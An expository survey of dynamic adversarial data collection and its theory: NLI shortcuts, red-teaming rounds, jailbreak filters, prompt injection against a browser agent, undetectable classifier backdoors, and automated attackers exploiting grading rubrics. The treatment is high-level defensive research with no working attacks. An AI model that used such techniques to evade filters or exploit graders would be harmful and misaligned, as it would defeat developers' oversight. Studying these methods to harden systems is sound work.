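# Whether Long-Run, Diverse Adversarial Data Collection Yields Broad Robustness

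## What adversarial data collection is and what broad robustness would require

In adversarial data collection, people or programs gather examples for an AI model by trying to make it fail while they see its answers. In dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), developers then retrain the model on what the attackers found, replace the old version with the new one and repeat the process. Each cycle of finding failures, checking their labels and retraining is called a round. In standard collection, the older practice, writers produce examples without seeing a model.

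Developers who run many rounds of adversarial data collection hope to make a model broadly robust, meaning that it rarely fails on attacks like those in its training data, on new kinds of attack, or on ordinary text from unfamiliar sources. Researchers disagree about whether more rounds and more varied attackers produce broad robustness or only fix the failures that somebody happened to find.

Much of the early evidence concerns classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few categories, such as offensive or harmless. Researchers usually make a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned general patterns from a lot of text and training it a little further on examples labeled with the correct category. The task they have studied most is natural language inference (NLI). The model receives a passage, called the premise, and a sentence, called the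 hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). For example, "The actor paid the judge" entails "The judge received money from the actor" but not "The judge paid the actor", even though that last sentence uses the same words as the premise.

### One round, step by step

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran this loop for twenty rounds on ten paragraphs from old books. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read a paragraph and wrote a sentence that it either implied or did not. In the last round, a worker who read the paragraph about the physicist Michael Faraday wrote that he had at least nine uncles or aunts. The paragraph does imply this, but the model immediately returned the wrong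 verdict.

A writer earns a bonus only if the sentence fools the model and passes a check by other workers. At least three of them label the same pair without seeing the writer's label. If all three agree, the example stays; if not, two more people vote, and the researchers keep the example only when four of the five agree. Each writer produces ten sentences for a paragraph, which gives them time to learn how the model behaves. After 550 sentences, about a day's work, the researchers fine-tune the model on all the data so far, and the next writers face the new version.

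The usual measure of progress is the fooling rate, the share of submitted examples that people judge correctly and the model gets wrong.

### Why crowd-written data contain shortcuts

The case for having people write examples against a model starts with the habits they fall into when they write thousands of sentences for pay without one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. On SNLI, a large crowdsourced NLI dataset, it found the right label about 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Writers often used "nobody", "no" or "never" for contradictions, added a purpose or cause for neutral sentences, and replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", for entailments. Some of this probably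 came from the instructions, whose sample answer turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

Models learn such habits because the habits lead to correct answers. Three strong NLI systems of the time scored 92 to 93% on the SNLI test items whose labels could be predicted from the hypothesis alone and 69 to 73% on the others.

Another shortcut involves both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In MultiNLI, another standard training set, they counted 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. They then built a test set, HANS, from sentence templates, many of which break the rule. Four models that had done well on the ordinary test got less than 10% right in most of the rule-breaking cases, where chance is 50%. Inputs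 like these, which models get wrong for the same reason, make up a failure family, and one repair could in principle fix them all.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also guess labels from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than people, wrote the data. But the problem can be avoided. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two language models that saw only the hypothesis scored between 21 and 29%, below the 33% expected by chance.

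Writers working against a live model earn a bonus for sentences that fool it. Once the model has learned that "never" signals a contradiction, a writer no longer earns the bonus for another contradiction containing "never", but can earn it for a sentence in which the word misleads the model.

### Where the practice came from

In an early version from 2011, *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers to find web pages that a hate-speech detector would wrongly pass as harmless, and paid more the more confident the detector was in its mistake. The detector misclassified 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% in the sampling check that companies normally used. The design took several attempts. In one, workers submitted random pages and insisted that the detector was wrong about them, which is why someone else has to check the labels.

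Another approach comes from computer security, where a contest called Build It Break It Fix It had some teams write programs and others look for security flaws. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, adapted the contest to language processing. "Builders" entered systems, and "breakers" wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences, hoping that a system would get one right and the other wrong. The researchers' rationale was that ordinary training does little to make a system handle rare constructions, since mistakes on them barely affect its average score. Their contest had no repair stage. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, added one. Crowd workers tried to get offensive messages past a filter, and the researchers retrained the filter and repeated the process.

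In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the loop to inference on a much larger scale, collecting about 163,000 training examples over three rounds. Writers received a passage and a target label, saw the probability the model gave to each label, and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Presenting that work, Meta AI (2020), then called Facebook AI, wrote that the harder a system is to fool, the stronger its ability to understand language. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described a web platform where anyone could attack current models on inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. They hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which better models draw out better attacks, which then train better models.

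### Two readings of the same loop

Wallace and colleagues state the optimistic reading carefully: in the limit, the process would ideally cover most of the phenomena that matter for a task. Kiela and colleagues are bolder. As long as evaluation keeps counting the earlier rounds, they expect attackers to remove any bias of the model in the limit. The rival reading is that each round patches what it sampled while the attackers move on. The optimistic reading needs four things to be true at once, and the patching reading needs only one of them to fail. (Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, turn several of them into explicit mathematical assumptions.)

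Broad robustness first requires that failures fall into a limited number of families. Some evidence suggests they do. Attenberg and colleagues concluded that the errors their workers found came from coherent areas the detector had missed and were not isolated, and the HANS sentences clearly belong together. But a few large families could exist alongside a great many small ones, and Ettinger and colleagues were worried about rare constructions. The number of families may also grow, because a model that accepts longer inputs or uses new tools can fail in new ways.

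Attackers must also keep reaching families of failures that nobody has repaired. The bonus encourages this, and the messages that Dinan and colleagues collected show attackers changing their approach. Profanity appeared in 18% of the offensive messages from standard collection, 2.6% from the first adversarial round and 1.2% from the third. Messages with the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8% over the same three rounds. These figures could mean that attackers were exploring new kinds of failure or only that they were avoiding the most recent fix. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing the data's coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible failures it represents, which a count of profanities cannot measure.

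A repair also has to work beyond the examples that prompted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like sentences to the training data, most of their models did very well on HANS. They then left some sentence types out of the added data and tested the models on those types. BERT, a widely used language model, did well on sentences that open with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", though the added data contained none. But it scored zero on passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow. The added data still contained many passive sentences whose hypothesis does not follow, and BERT had probably learned to reject all passives, a new shortcut in place of the one the repair removed.

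Finally, repairs have to last, which is called retention. Kiela and colleagues warn of cyclical progress, in which writers concentrate on the newest weakness and the model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. Developers commonly guard against this by retraining on data from all rounds together, as both Dinan and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues did.

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell the readings apart while attacks and repairs are still under way. In its experiment, an automated attacker looks for bad answers that score well under a grading rubric, and a repair step rewrites the rubric. After the first repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, and a second round of repair patched those too. It is still disputed whether a third, tenth or fiftieth attack would succeed as often.

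### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to selecting examples because a model gets them wrong. A dataset that keeps only those examples can lose every phenomenon the model already handles, however central to the task. They call this behaviour mode-seeking, meaning that the data cluster around a few weak spots and stop representing the whole range. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed a related problem, which is that deleting all the contradictions that contain "no" because they are too easy makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

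The objection was to test sets. In a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called adversarial collection promising as a source of training data but "unfixably broken" as a source of benchmarks. A model scores zero on a test made entirely of its own errors, as would a person on a test made entirely of theirs.

Training data can suffer from a milder form of the problem, in which strange examples crowd out ordinary ones. Dinan and colleagues' filter began with an F1 score of 83.3 on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. F1 combines the share of offensive comments a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score fell to 78.0 after three adversarial rounds, compared with 82.1 after the same amount of standard data. The training mix still included the Wikipedia comments, so leaving them out cannot explain the loss. Part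 of it may have come from tuning the filter's decision threshold on the new messages. Kiela and colleagues sensibly recommend training on adversarial and ordinary data together and testing on both, but the Wikipedia scores suggest that mixing does not always prevent the damage.

### Four tests that are easy to confuse

People who call a model "more robust" after several rounds may be referring to any of four tests. The easiest to run uses new examples from the same attackers, under the same instructions. The fooling rate measures performance only on this test, and Nie and colleagues point out that their rates are comparable between rounds only if the writers stay equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. They switched to a stronger type of model after the first round, so the later fall in the rate cannot be credited to the new data alone. A fooling rate can also fall for a bad reason.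 Dinan and colleagues' workers submitted only offensive messages, so a filter that flagged every message would have had a fooling rate of zero.

A harder test uses stronger versions of a known attack, which keep the same idea but allow more attempts, better knowledge of the model or more freedom to change the input. The results mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what it may see and what resources it may use. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) gives an example with models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution. Repair sharply reduced the number of exploits, but an attack that adapted to the repaired model could still find some that raised the grade.

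Held-out attacks are kinds of attack that researchers leave out of the training data and use only for testing. The sentence types that McCoy and colleagues omitted from training are a small example. They also tried BERT on other researchers' word-overlap test, which used comparisons absent from HANS ("the cat is not nastier than the dog"). Training on HANS-like sentences helped a great deal on the short items and only modestly on the long ones. Testing on held-out attacks comes closest to what a released chatbot faces, since someone who wants to jailbreak it (use prompts to get around its safety training) can pick a method that its developers never saw.

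Ordinary out-of-distribution data are inputs from a different source or in a different style than the training data, with no attacker involved, such as court transcripts for a model trained on encyclopedia articles. A model may handle these inputs well and still be fooled by a determined attacker, or the reverse, so broad robustness requires good results on both held-out attacks and out-of-distribution data. In the twenty-round study, the fooling rate fell as the model improved, yet on two outside datasets the final model did about as well as one trained on standard data.

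## Theory: whether finding and repairing failures one after another can exhaust them

Majumdar and Chavan start with the set of all possible attacks on a system. An attack may be one prompt, a conversation, or a prompt with the documents and tools available to the model. The current model withstands some, and the rest are open failures. In each round, attackers report some open failures and developers update the model. Majumdar and Chavan ask whether any round ever leaves no open failures.

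Finding and repairing failures one after another provably exhausts them if the set of failures is finite and three conditions hold. The discovery condition is that every unrepaired failure has at least a fixed chance, ε, of turning up in the next round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The repair condition is that developers fix every failure that turns up before the next round begins. The retention condition is that no later update undoes a fix.

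### A fixed, finite set of failures

Take a single open failure. In the next round attackers find it with probability at least ε, and then developers fix it and it stays fixed. It therefore survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. If there are N failures, the probability that at least one survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which gives

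P(something is still open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the loop finishes with probability 1. The rounds do not have to be independent, and attackers may change their approach, provided that no open failure's chance drops below ε. Majumdar and Chavan verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so any doubt is about whether the conditions hold.

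Rearranging the bound shows that ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to find and repair every failure with probability 1 − δ. With a discovery chance of 0.01 and a target of 95%, that is about 990 rounds for 1,000 failures and about 1,680 for a million. A thousand times as many failures therefore requires less than twice as many rounds, while halving ε doubles the number. In practice N and ε are linked, because attackers on a fixed budget who face more failures will find each one less often.

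The discovery condition is also easy to satisfy formally. A program that types 50 random characters from an alphabet of 27 produces any given 50-character prompt with a probability of less than 1 in 10⁷¹. The theorem applies because this probability is above zero, but the possible wait is far too long to be useful, so the theorem's practical value depends on how large ε is.

### A set that keeps growing

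Majumdar and Chavan then let the set of possible failures grow. Their example is an attack that fills a long prompt with demonstrations of the behavior the attacker wants. This attack is possible only when the model can read a long prompt.

The earlier argument extends to a growing set of failures if each failure has its own chance of being discovered, starting when it first becomes possible. The argument then applies to each failure separately. With probability 1, developers eventually repair any given failure, and they eventually repair all failures that fit within any fixed input length. Yet there may never be a time when no failures remain. For example, suppose there is an endless numbered list of attacks, and after round t a defense stops the first t of them. Attack 500 stops working at round 500 and never works again, but after every round infinitely many other attacks still work.

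The backlog of open failures can be large even when the loop works well. Suppose five new failures appear in each round, and attackers find each open one with probability 0.01 in any given round. An average failure then lasts about 100 rounds, and the number open at any time settles at around 500, any one of which could be enough for an attacker.

OpenAI describes a similar problem with its AI browser agent, which carries out tasks on the web. Outsiders can attack the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page for it to read. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop in which OpenAI searches for new attacks, retrains the agent on them and releases the new version. The company calls the range of places where an attack could appear "effectively unbounded" and does not expect ever to solve the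 problem completely.

### Fixing one failure or a whole family

In the argument so far, each fix repairs one failure. Suppose that there are 1,000 failures and that each round finds one at random, possibly one that developers have already fixed. When k remain unfixed, a round finds one of them with probability k/1,000, so the next fix takes 1,000/k rounds on average. Summing these waits from k = 1,000 down to k = 1 gives 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 7,485 rounds. The waits grow as fewer failures remain, so the first 500 fixes take only about 693 of those rounds, while the last ten take about 2,929.

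Suppose instead that the same failures fall into ten families of 100, and that finding any one failure lets developers repair every failure in its family. The sum becomes 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), and the expected wait falls to about 29 rounds.

Much of the optimistic reading depends on this difference, but the theorem does not explain its source. Majumdar and Chavan assume that the families exist and that one discovery closes an entire family. A held-out attack fails against the retrained model only if it belongs to a family that developers have already closed. Developers cannot tell from the examples where a family ends, as the new error on passives in McCoy and colleagues' experiment showed.

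Families also differ in how easy they are to find. If attackers find family i with probability at least ηᵢ per round, the expected number of rounds needed to close them all is at most the sum of 1/ηᵢ. With nine families at 0.1 and one at 0.001, the bound is 9 × 10 + 1,000 = 1,090 rounds, nearly all of it due to the rare family. After 20 rounds, the number Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran with crowd workers, each common family has about a 0.88 chance of being closed, but the rare one still has about a 0.98 chance of being open.

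Over those 20 rounds, the fooling rate could fall steeply as attackers found unrepaired failures less often, but the rate would not reveal the rare family. If a round consists of 550 attempts, as it did in the twenty-round study, a chance of 0.001 per round is roughly 1 in 550,000 per attempt. After public release, a million similar attempts would find the family at least once with a probability of about 0.84.

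Jones, Tong and colleagues studied this gap between testing and release in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated the probability that each test query elicits a given harmful behavior, and found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. This let them use small tests to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries. Such forecasts help developers judge how much a test has missed, but they are less reliable for attackers who invent a different approach, because they are based on one sample of queries.

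### What different attackers add

The chance of discovering a failure in a given round may fall over time because the remaining failures are harder to find or because a company moves its testers to a newer product. Majumdar and Chavan show that the failure will still eventually be repaired if the sum of these chances grows without limit as rounds continue.

Suppose that the chance of finding a particular failure in round t is 1/t, starting with round 2. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound, and the probability that the failure is still open after round n is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (n − 1)/n, which equals 1/n and goes to zero. Developers eventually close the failure with probability 1, but the average wait is infinite. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the sum never reaches 1, and the failure has a probability of 1/2 of staying open forever, even though attackers have some chance of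 finding it in every round.

The same sum applies when testers use several discovery methods. If they pick one method per round, the overall chance of finding a given failure is each method's chance of finding it multiplied by how often they pick that method, added up over the methods. Suppose there are ten families, and automated testing finds five of them with probability 0.1 each but never finds the other five, while human testers find only those other five, also with probability 0.1 each. Picking a method by coin toss lowers each family's chance to 0.05 per round, but testers can then find all ten, with an expected wait of at most 200 rounds.

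For any particular failure, at least one method's chances of finding it must add up without limit on their own, because a finite number of finite sums cannot make an infinite one. The method can differ from failure to failure, which is the formal case for using varied attackers, but that case depends on the attackers having different blind spots. If a hundred attackers all overlook the same family of failures, the chance of finding it stays at zero. The same is true if the company has a capable method but almost never uses it.

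If several discovery methods run at once and tend to find the same failures, adding their rates in the formula overstates the chance of discovery. Reports of real incidents also count as a discovery method in the model, but they arrive after someone has exploited the failure, so a later repair cannot prevent that first harm. Experiments are needed to determine how much real attackers differ from one another.

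### How real retraining compares with the conditions

Majumdar and Chavan say openly that they assume all three conditions, and they call for long-term studies of deployed systems to check them.

The discovery condition is the hardest to check, because developers can estimate how easy a failure is to find only after someone has found it. In some known cases, the condition fails for all practical purposes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can deliberately hide a flaw in it using digital signatures, the technique that certifies electronic documents. A person with the secret key can change almost any input slightly and get whatever output they want. Without the key, finding even one input that reveals the flaw is computationally infeasible, however many testers look. This example rules out any general argument that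 enough searching finds every failure, though ordinary training may never produce a flaw so well hidden.

A more common worry is that attackers stop exploring. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The chance of finding anything outside that class then drops towards zero, as in the 1/t² example.

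The repair condition is easier to test, and the results are mixed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. They had a language model write about a thousand similar prompts per strategy, then trained a filter on them. The filter reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. For variants it was not trained on, such as requests written in a different code, the reduction was by a factor of more than 15.

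That is a strong result from so few examples, and much better than fixing prompts one at a time, but the theorem requires that nothing in the family works any more. Majumdar and Chavan allow for repairs that sometimes fail. If a repair closes a family only half the time, the bound on the wait doubles. But a filter that stops most of a family and never all of it does not meet even this weaker condition. The variants that still get through behave like a new, smaller family, which attackers may find less often.

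Software security is a harsher comparison because the attacker responds to each fix. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, the defender's change stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the change and found another way in. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they were not independent trials. People who attack a chatbot through its public interface cannot read its developers' changes, so the figure probably overstates their advantage. *P2Patch* (2026), whose method attacks each software patch and then strengthens it, reports that a new attack got around the patch in 68 of 163 rounds.

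A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a single successful retest shows very little. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 successful retests in a row. The repair condition also depends on each reported failure being real, because mislabeled examples can teach the model new mistakes.

Retention is the condition that ordinary retraining threatens most directly, since an update made for one purpose can alter behavior elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep changing after release, warns that fine-tuning a model for one narrow task may change what it refuses in other tasks. The usual safeguard is to retrain on every known attack, but this requires more training than updating an existing model. In the image-classifier experiments of *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual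 Robust Training* (2025), training from scratch on all known attacks took 100 passes through the data, while adding one new attack to an existing model took 25.

The theorem's conclusion fails if updates even occasionally undo earlier repairs. Suppose that attackers find each open family with probability 0.1 per round, and that each update reopens a closed one with probability 0.01. In the long run, each family is open about 9% of the time. With ten independent families, at least one is open about 61% of the time, however many rounds the developers run.

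Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every new filter must block, along with harmless prompts that it must let through. The harmless prompts rule out a filter that blocks everything. Testing against this collection can show that earlier repairs still work on the stored examples. Guaranteeing that a filter blocks a whole family of attacks would require a precise description of the family and a separate argument that the filter blocks every attack in it.

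### Vassilev's theorem and why updating matters

Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no fixed set of guardrails (the rules, filters and monitoring around a model) can stop every harmful prompt. The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

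The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where n is a large number. There are finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since adding a harmless preface to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

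A program could search through all prompts and proofs and output the first forbidden prompt for which a checker confirms the statement. This program would be short, because writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If it ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a short program, so the statement about it would be false. A checker that never confirms falsehoods can therefore confirm none of these statements, even though infinitely many are true. Vassilev gives a second version for models that accept only a limited amount of text.

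Vassilev concludes from this that some harmful prompts get past any policy, but that last step is doubtful. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about program length. A filter that refuses every request lets no attack through. To show that every usable filter has a gap, a proof would have to assume that the filter must answer harmless requests, and this one does not. The conclusion may well be right, and the long record of successful jailbreaks makes it plausible, but the theorem supports it less firmly than NIST suggested when it announced the result in June 2026.

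Every fixed set of guardrails could have a gap without any single gap lasting. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (2020) compares adversarial training to taking a statement that a system of rules can't prove and adding it as a new rule. The enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own, and this remains true after any finite number of additions. But each statement stops being a problem once someone adds it. Incompleteness therefore implies that some failure is open in each round, but not that the same failure stays open throughout. In the numbered list of attacks, for example, the defense stops one more attack each round, so some attack always works even though each one is eventually stopped.

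The two results would contradict each other for a finite set of attacks if they applied to the same defenses. Once developers have blocked every attack in the set, their defense is complete, so it cannot belong to a class in which every defense has a gap. Majumdar and Chavan conclude that the incompleteness claim must concern either a larger set of attacks or a more restricted class of defenses.

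Vassilev also recommends constant updating, because a prompt that beat the old rules may not beat the new ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured the effect of updating a jailbreak detector, using jailbreaks and ordinary requests from ten months of 2023. When they left the detector unchanged after the first month, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining weekly on the detector's own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the misses from 4% to 0.3% under a stricter limit on false alarms. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, and it failed on completely new kinds. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, which by design is not true of adversarial data collection.

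Even if some failure always remains, developers can try to make finding it cost more than it is worth, which is the goal Vassilev sets in NIST's announcement. Majumdar and Chavan work out when this happens in a simplified contest over a single vulnerability. The attacker gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the speed of repair reaches a threshold. That threshold rises with the value of the exploit and the attacker's skill, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. A defender can therefore make up for slow discovery with fast repair. The simulations use illustrative numbers that were not fitted to real attacks, so how close any current system is to the threshold is unknown.

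## Theory: why a model retrained on its own errors can stop improving

Majumdar and Chavan assume that a corrected error stays corrected. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, drop that assumption. Their learner always gets a small share of its training data wrong and can repeat errors that were corrected earlier, but their annotators find every mistake in every round. The paper proves that error falls quickly over the first three rounds but may never fall below a certain level after that.

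### The model

The theory concerns classifiers with two categories. Developers want a low error rate on a fixed target distribution, which represents all the inputs they care about. They begin with a dataset collected in the standard way, which may contain few or no examples of some important kinds of input. At least one classifier the learner could produce labels every input correctly, so zero error is possible in principle.

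In each round, developers fit a classifier that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of its training data. Annotators then return exactly the inputs in the target distribution that this classifier gets wrong, in their natural proportions. Developers mix this batch with the starting data and all earlier batches, usually in equal parts, and fit the next classifier to the mixture. The final system labels each input by a majority vote of all the classifiers.

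An error rate of ε may not be low enough, because a classifier with 95% accuracy can still do badly in practice if the inputs it receives after release come mostly from the 5% it gets wrong. The aim is therefore to get far below ε.

### A perfect learner needs three rounds

Suppose first that ε is zero, so each classifier gets everything in its training mixture right. It can still make mistakes on kinds of input that the mixture lacks. The second classifier's mixture contains all the first one's mistakes, so the second classifier repeats none of them. The third repeats none of the mistakes of the first two. At most one of the three is then wrong on any input, so the majority vote is always correct.

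The newest classifier on its own has no such guarantee, since it may fail on something that no earlier classifier got wrong. But at most 100 classifiers can have an error above 1%, because each one exposes a new region covering more than 1% of the target distribution, and these regions cannot overlap.

### An imperfect learner

Now let ε be 0.05, and suppose the starting data match the target distribution. The first classifier gets at most 5% of inputs wrong. The second trains on a mixture that is half starting data and half the first one's mistakes. It gets at most 5% of this mixture wrong, so even if all its errors fall in one half, it gets at most 10% of that half wrong. It therefore repeats at most 10% of the first classifier's mistakes. By the same reasoning, the third classifier, whose mixture has three equal parts, gets at most 15% of any part wrong.

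The majority vote fails only where at least two classifiers fail together. Multiplying the limits gives a bound for each pair:

- first and second: ε × 2ε = 2ε²
- first and third: ε × 3ε = 3ε²
- second and third: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

The vote's error is at most the sum, 11ε². For ε = 0.05, this is 2.75%, a little over half the original 5%. For ε above 1/11, or about 9%, the bound is no better than the guarantee for a single classifier.

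If the starting data differ from the target distribution, the bound grows by 8εΔ, where Δ is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often a pair disagrees on one distribution and how often it disagrees on the other. With Δ = 0.1, the bound on the vote's error rises to 6.75%, compared with 15% for the first classifier alone.

Developers who release only their newest model do not get this benefit. For a single classifier trained on equal parts, the guarantee gets worse each round, from 5% to 10% to 15%, because the starting data make up a smaller share of the mixture.

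### How old lessons lose their weight

By the twentieth classifier, the mixture has 20 equal parts, each weighted 5%. The learner could get one entire part wrong and still meet its 5% error limit if it got everything else right. The mistakes from the first round are still in the training data, but their weight is now too small to guarantee that the model handles them correctly.

Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when developers train it on something new. The usual safeguard is replay, which means retraining on old data along with new. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on adapting an open language model, describes replay as simple and effective. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) includes it in a training loop in which one language model acts as both attacker and defender. But the theoretical model already replays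 every earlier batch in full, and forgetting can still happen. Replay preserves what a model learned from old data only if that data has enough weight compared with the model's remaining error.

Choosing the weights more cleverly does not remove the problem, as a constructed example in the proof shows. For ε = 0.05, the example has 3,200 equally likely inputs. Each of the first 40 classifiers gets the same input x wrong, along with 39 others that only it gets wrong, so x makes up just 2.5% of each batch of mistakes. A new classifier that gets x and 39 fresh inputs wrong therefore fails on 2.5% of every earlier batch and 1.25% of the starting data. Both rates are well within the 5% limit, so training never forces the learner to correct x.

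After 40 classifiers, new classifiers in the example start to repeat old sets of mistakes. Under any mixture, the weights of the 40 sets add up to at most 1, so at least one set has a weight of 2.5% or less. The next classifier can repeat that whole set, and its failure on x in the rest of the mixture adds at most another 2.5%. The total stays within 5%, and the same step works in every later round. Changing how much each classifier's vote counts does not help, because every classifier gets x wrong.

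The vote's error in this example is at least 1 in 3,200, or about 0.03%. The general lower bound is ε²/8. A similar bound holds even for simple classifiers that only mark off two intervals on a line, so the problem isn't caused by using very flexible models.

Shirali and colleagues conclude that data collection has no provable benefit beyond three rounds. This is true of how the guarantee scales with ε, but further rounds could still greatly reduce the error without contradicting either theorem. At ε = 0.05, for example, the three-round guarantee is 2.75% and the floor is 0.03%, which is 88 times lower.

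### Disputed labels

The results so far assume that every input has a correct label and that annotators know it. In practice, some inputs are ambiguous, and some labels are wrong. Shirali and colleagues represent this by giving random labels to a fixed share of the target distribution.

Suppose 10% of inputs are disputed, with ε still 0.05. No classifier can do better than chance on their random labels, so it gets half of them wrong, which is 5% of all inputs. Its other mistakes make up at most another 5%. Disputed items are therefore at least half of the mistakes that annotators return. The next training mixture is half starting data and half mistakes, so at least 30% of it is disputed items.

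A better learner makes the batches more concentrated on disputed items. If ε is 0.01, these items make up at least five sixths of the first batch, because the classifier makes few other mistakes. The theorem applies when the share of random labels is larger than ε, and the effect lasts for a number of rounds proportional to the ratio of that share to ε. During those rounds, the classifiers learn less from the inputs that have a right answer and may do unexpectedly badly on them.

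Checking labels is the obvious defense, and it seems to be more necessary for adversarial data. In the twenty-round study, Wallace and colleagues kept 63% of the examples written against the updated model after checking, compared with 70% of those written without a model. Nie and colleagues checked the labels of their test examples but not of every training example, so the problem the theorem describes could still occur. Discarding whatever annotators disagree about also removes real borderline cases, which a filter for offensive messages still has to classify.

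### Collecting mistakes in layers

In the 3,200-input example, annotators always attack a single classifier, so the shared mistake x is a small part of every batch. If they attacked the majority vote instead, x would be the only mistake they could return. Shirali and colleagues build a layered design on this idea.

Developers first run three ordinary rounds and combine the classifiers by voting. Annotators collect examples that the combined classifier gets wrong, and a second run of three rounds begins from a mixture of these examples and the starting data. A third run also includes examples that the second run's combined classifier gets wrong. The final system takes a majority vote of the three combined classifiers, after nine rounds of fitting in total.

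The error of this system is at most of order ε³. A single run reduces the error to order ε², but a second layer may not square it again to order ε⁴, because a later vote can repeat a share of order ε of an earlier vote's mistakes. Those mistakes cover a share of order ε² of all inputs, so the overlap is of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues also construct a case in which the error never falls below ε³/2.

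The upper bound, 543ε³, has such a large constant that the guarantee is useful only when ε is small. At ε = 0.05, the bound is 6.8%, worse than the 5% for a single classifier. It is lower than the 11ε² bound for three simple rounds only when ε is below about 2%. At ε = 0.01, it is 0.05%, about half the simple design's 0.11%. Adding a third layer would take 27 rounds, more than the longest study Shirali and colleagues knew of.

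Older theory did much better by combining three classifiers. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) trained a second classifier on data that the first classified correctly half the time, and a third on inputs where the first two disagreed. If each has an error of at most a on its own training distribution, their majority vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³. For a = 0.05, this bound is 0.73%, and using the whole procedure to produce each of the three classifiers lowers it to 0.016%. Further repetition makes the error arbitrarily small.

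In Schapire's method, each layer passes a reweighted distribution to the next, and all later examples come from it, but in the layered design, annotators always return mistakes in their natural proportions, so rare mistakes stay rare within each run. The floors therefore apply to particular ways of collecting and mixing data, and other ways of learning from errors can in principle get below them. However, Schapire's method may need examples from a very small part of the original distribution, which can take a long time to find.

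Shirali and colleagues analyze two versions of a similar alternative, in which developers add each new classifier to a growing combination instead of relying on a growing dataset to preserve what earlier classifiers learned. This is close to boosting, the family of methods that began with Schapire's result.

In one setup, developers build a weighted combination of classifiers. In each round, annotators return the inputs that the current combination gets wrong or only narrowly right, and developers train a new classifier on these and add it with a small weight. The combination always converges to the correct classifier, but the bound on its error is proportional to the number of possible inputs divided by the square root of the number of rounds. For prompts of 50 characters from an alphabet of 27, the bound would take more than 10³⁵ rounds to become informative.

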